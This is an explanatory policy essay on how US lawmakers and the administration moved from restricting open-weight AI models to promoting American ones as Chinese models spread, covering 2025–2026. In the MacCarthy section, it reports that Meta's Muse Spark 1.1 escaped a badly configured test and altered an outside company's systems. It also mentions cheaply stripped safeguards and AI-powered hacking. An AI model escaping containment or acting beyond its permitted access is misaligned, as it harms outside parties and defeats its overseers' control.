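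Hawley repeated the military claim the next day in a letter asking Zuckerberg to testify. He listed among her allegations that Meta's own AI "has been used for Chinese military purposes" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth*, 2025). Fifteen months later, he summarised her testimony differently, writing in a letter of 16 July 2026 that she had testified that Meta helped China develop "its own AI models", which the Chinese military uses (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026).

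The new version fits 2026 better, since the PLA now asks for DeepSeek and Qwen by name. But it makes the accusation depend on how much those models derive from Llama, where her evidence is weakest.

Hawley's inquiry is mainly about whether Meta misled Congress and whether anyone has obstructed his subcommittee. In his letter, he demands documents about Meta's arbitration case against Wynn-Williams and asks Meta to explain any facts in her testimony that it disputes. He does not ask Meta to stop publishing weights. In January 2025, however, he had introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban Americans from exporting AI technology to China. The ban could apply to open releases in the same way as McCaul's bill. Congress has not passed Hawley's bill.

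### From DeepSeek to the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, a week after BIS issued its rule. According to Axios, a senior official had just told reporters that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts". R1 made the lower end of that range look more likely.

Moolenaar's committee at first asked for more export controls. Its bipartisan report of 16 April 2025 called DeepSeek a "profound threat" and accused it of training on data taken unlawfully from American companies. The committee recommended new restrictions on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* lists a companion recommendation to address the risks from Chinese models.

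Other members of Congress concluded instead that the government should encourage people to adopt American models. One speaker made this case at a House hearing on DeepSeek, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, warning that China could come to lead the world's AI infrastructure if it surpassed the United States in open-weight models. Nick Clegg had argued much the same for Meta in November 2024, but he had described the danger as a possibility, and by the time of the hearing DeepSeek was a well-known example of it.

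Moolenaar set out his own policy in June. *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) summarises an eight-part plan he had sent to the Commerce Department. Seven parts concern chips, data centres and alliances. The other would keep the weights of the most advanced models "under U.S. jurisdiction" by requiring companies to train them in the United States. He called weights the most "weaponizable" part of an AI system, but the summary does not mention ChatBIT or Llama.

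It is not clear how the plan would have affected open releases. A company could meet its requirement by training a model in Texas and then publish the weights, which would put copies outside American jurisdiction within hours. Moolenaar may have been thinking only of closed models.

His letter also used an argument that safety advocates had long made against Meta. He feared that advanced AI would soon let people without expert training make biological weapons, and that China would share such AI with anyone, whereas the worry in 2024 had been about AI that Americans gave away.

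The same week, members of both parties announced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries. The bill would not restrict what American developers can publish.

President Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists "encouraging open-source and open-weight AI models" among the main steps for speeding up innovation. According to the plan, start-ups can use open models without depending on a supplier, businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academic research needs them. The plan also says that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", and that America should therefore have leading open models "founded on American values". Its passage on open models does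 not name Llama or ChatBIT.

The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release. It proposed help such as easier access to computing power for researchers and start-ups, and assigned NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had been considering whether the government should restrict open models.

Dean Ball, who opposed restrictions and had called ChatBIT the least impactful use of AI he had covered, joined the White House in 2025 and helped write the plan. His role is the most direct link between the argument of November 2024 and later policy.

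### Chinese models as the new target

By 2026, many American companies were building products on Chinese open-weight models, and Congress began to treat that as the main problem. In March, *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued that open models give China another way to lead in AI. Factories, robot makers and laboratories that use cheap models produce specialised data, which may bring advantages that closed American models cannot easily copy, even if those models keep the best test scores. The prediction is speculative, but it gives the government a reason to care about how widely people use a country's models as well as how good they are.

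On 29 April, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation into Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. A week earlier, the White House had accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The committees first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The investigation was still under way at the end of July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

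That summer some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led a campaign against the idea. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia and Microsoft (2026) both hosted, argued that open weights lower prices through competition and save customers from being locked in to one supplier. These arguments are reasonable, but they also suit the companies, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

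In August the administration finished a voluntary system for reviewing the risks of advanced AI models. It did not publish the details, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the system apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew thought this might mean the administration wanted more open-weight models made in the US.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributed the gap partly to the industry campaign. He opposed a general ban on open models but wanted the government to assess them before release and outlaw any that failed, including American ones. One of his examples was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a badly configured test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta was about to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he saw no sense in exempting it from the tests because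 it was open.

MacCarthy is concerned about bioweapons, hacking and models that escape control, and does not mention ChatBIT or the Chinese military. He thinks a ban could work because most people get weights from Hugging Face or use them through American cloud companies, which the law can reach. A ban would deter an ordinary business but do little about a PLA laboratory. He accepts that American law stops at the border and proposes an agreement with China to close that gap.

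Congress meanwhile moved towards promoting American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on a bill to encourage their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights, meaning legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. The institute publishes City Journal, which in 2024 ran an argument for the stronger export powers in the ENFORCE Act.

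### The House report of November 2026

The two committees published their findings on 20 November. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy, and that companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that the United States lacks "a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the ...". Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

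The chairmen want the government to let American developers of open-weight models use federal computing resources, and to direct its own agencies to use the resulting models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes twelve recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

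Llama and ChatBIT do not appear in the list of findings and recommendations or in the opening of the chairmen's foreword. Garbarino and Moolenaar instead cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecoms companies whose equipment small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because switching models is usually easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers, although the chairmen say a switch can take months. Their better point is that a model can end up in other products under a new name, so a company may not know it is using that model. A model might also have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss.

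In 2024, after the Jamestown article came out, Moolenaar complained that China was exploiting "our open-access technology", as quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. In 2026 he wanted the government to help Americans produce more of it. The positions are at least partly consistent, because in both cases he objected to an advantage for China. The best-known open models in 2024 were American and China could take them, but by 2026 the leading ones were Chinese and American companies had come to rely on them.

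Still, the PLA could download any open-weight model that the US government helped to build. If that model won customers because it was clearly better than the Chinese models, and not just cheaper or more trusted, it would give the PLA capabilities that the Chinese models lack.

The chairmen's warnings about hacking have a similar problem. The House Homeland Security Committee report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairmen also note that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars. Both dangers come from publishing a capable model's weights, so an equally capable American open model would pose them too.

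### Why the argument changed

Apart from Hawley, politicians mostly stopped using the argument from ChatBIT, though no official in these documents said it was wrong. Several things happened at once that could explain why they stopped.

The spread of Chinese models through American business probably did more to change Moolenaar's mind than DeepSeek's success. By October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese, and the committees had collected documents from American companies explaining why they preferred Chinese models. DeepSeek's success made it harder to blame China's military AI on Llama, since Chinese models are as good as Llama or better. But three months after DeepSeek's R1 came out, Moolenaar's committee was asking for tighter controls on American models.

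The change of administration explains part of the shift in the executive branch. Trump's officials wanted fewer rules and more American exports, and they brought in people like Ball who already favoured open models. Biden's officials had exempted open weights before they left, so open releases were already allowed, but the new administration encouraged them. In the House, McCaul, the main sponsor of the ENFORCE Act, had given up the chairmanship of the Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2025, so he no longer controlled the committee that would have had to revive the bill.

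Lobbying seems to have had the most effect in the summer of 2026, when the administration left open models out of its reviews. It had less success with the House chairmen, who accepted that America needs open models but wanted to keep Chinese ones out of government work. Trump's team was more cautious than the chairmen. Two days before the House report, Reuters reported that the team was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to avoid angering industry or Beijing.

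None of these explanations depends on whether Llama helped the PLA. Moolenaar could believe that it did and still want American open models, because by 2026 withholding them would have left the market to China. Safety advocates' worry has changed less because it was mainly about dangerous models in anyone's hands, not just China's. MacCarthy's version of that worry now covers both Kimi and Muse Spark.
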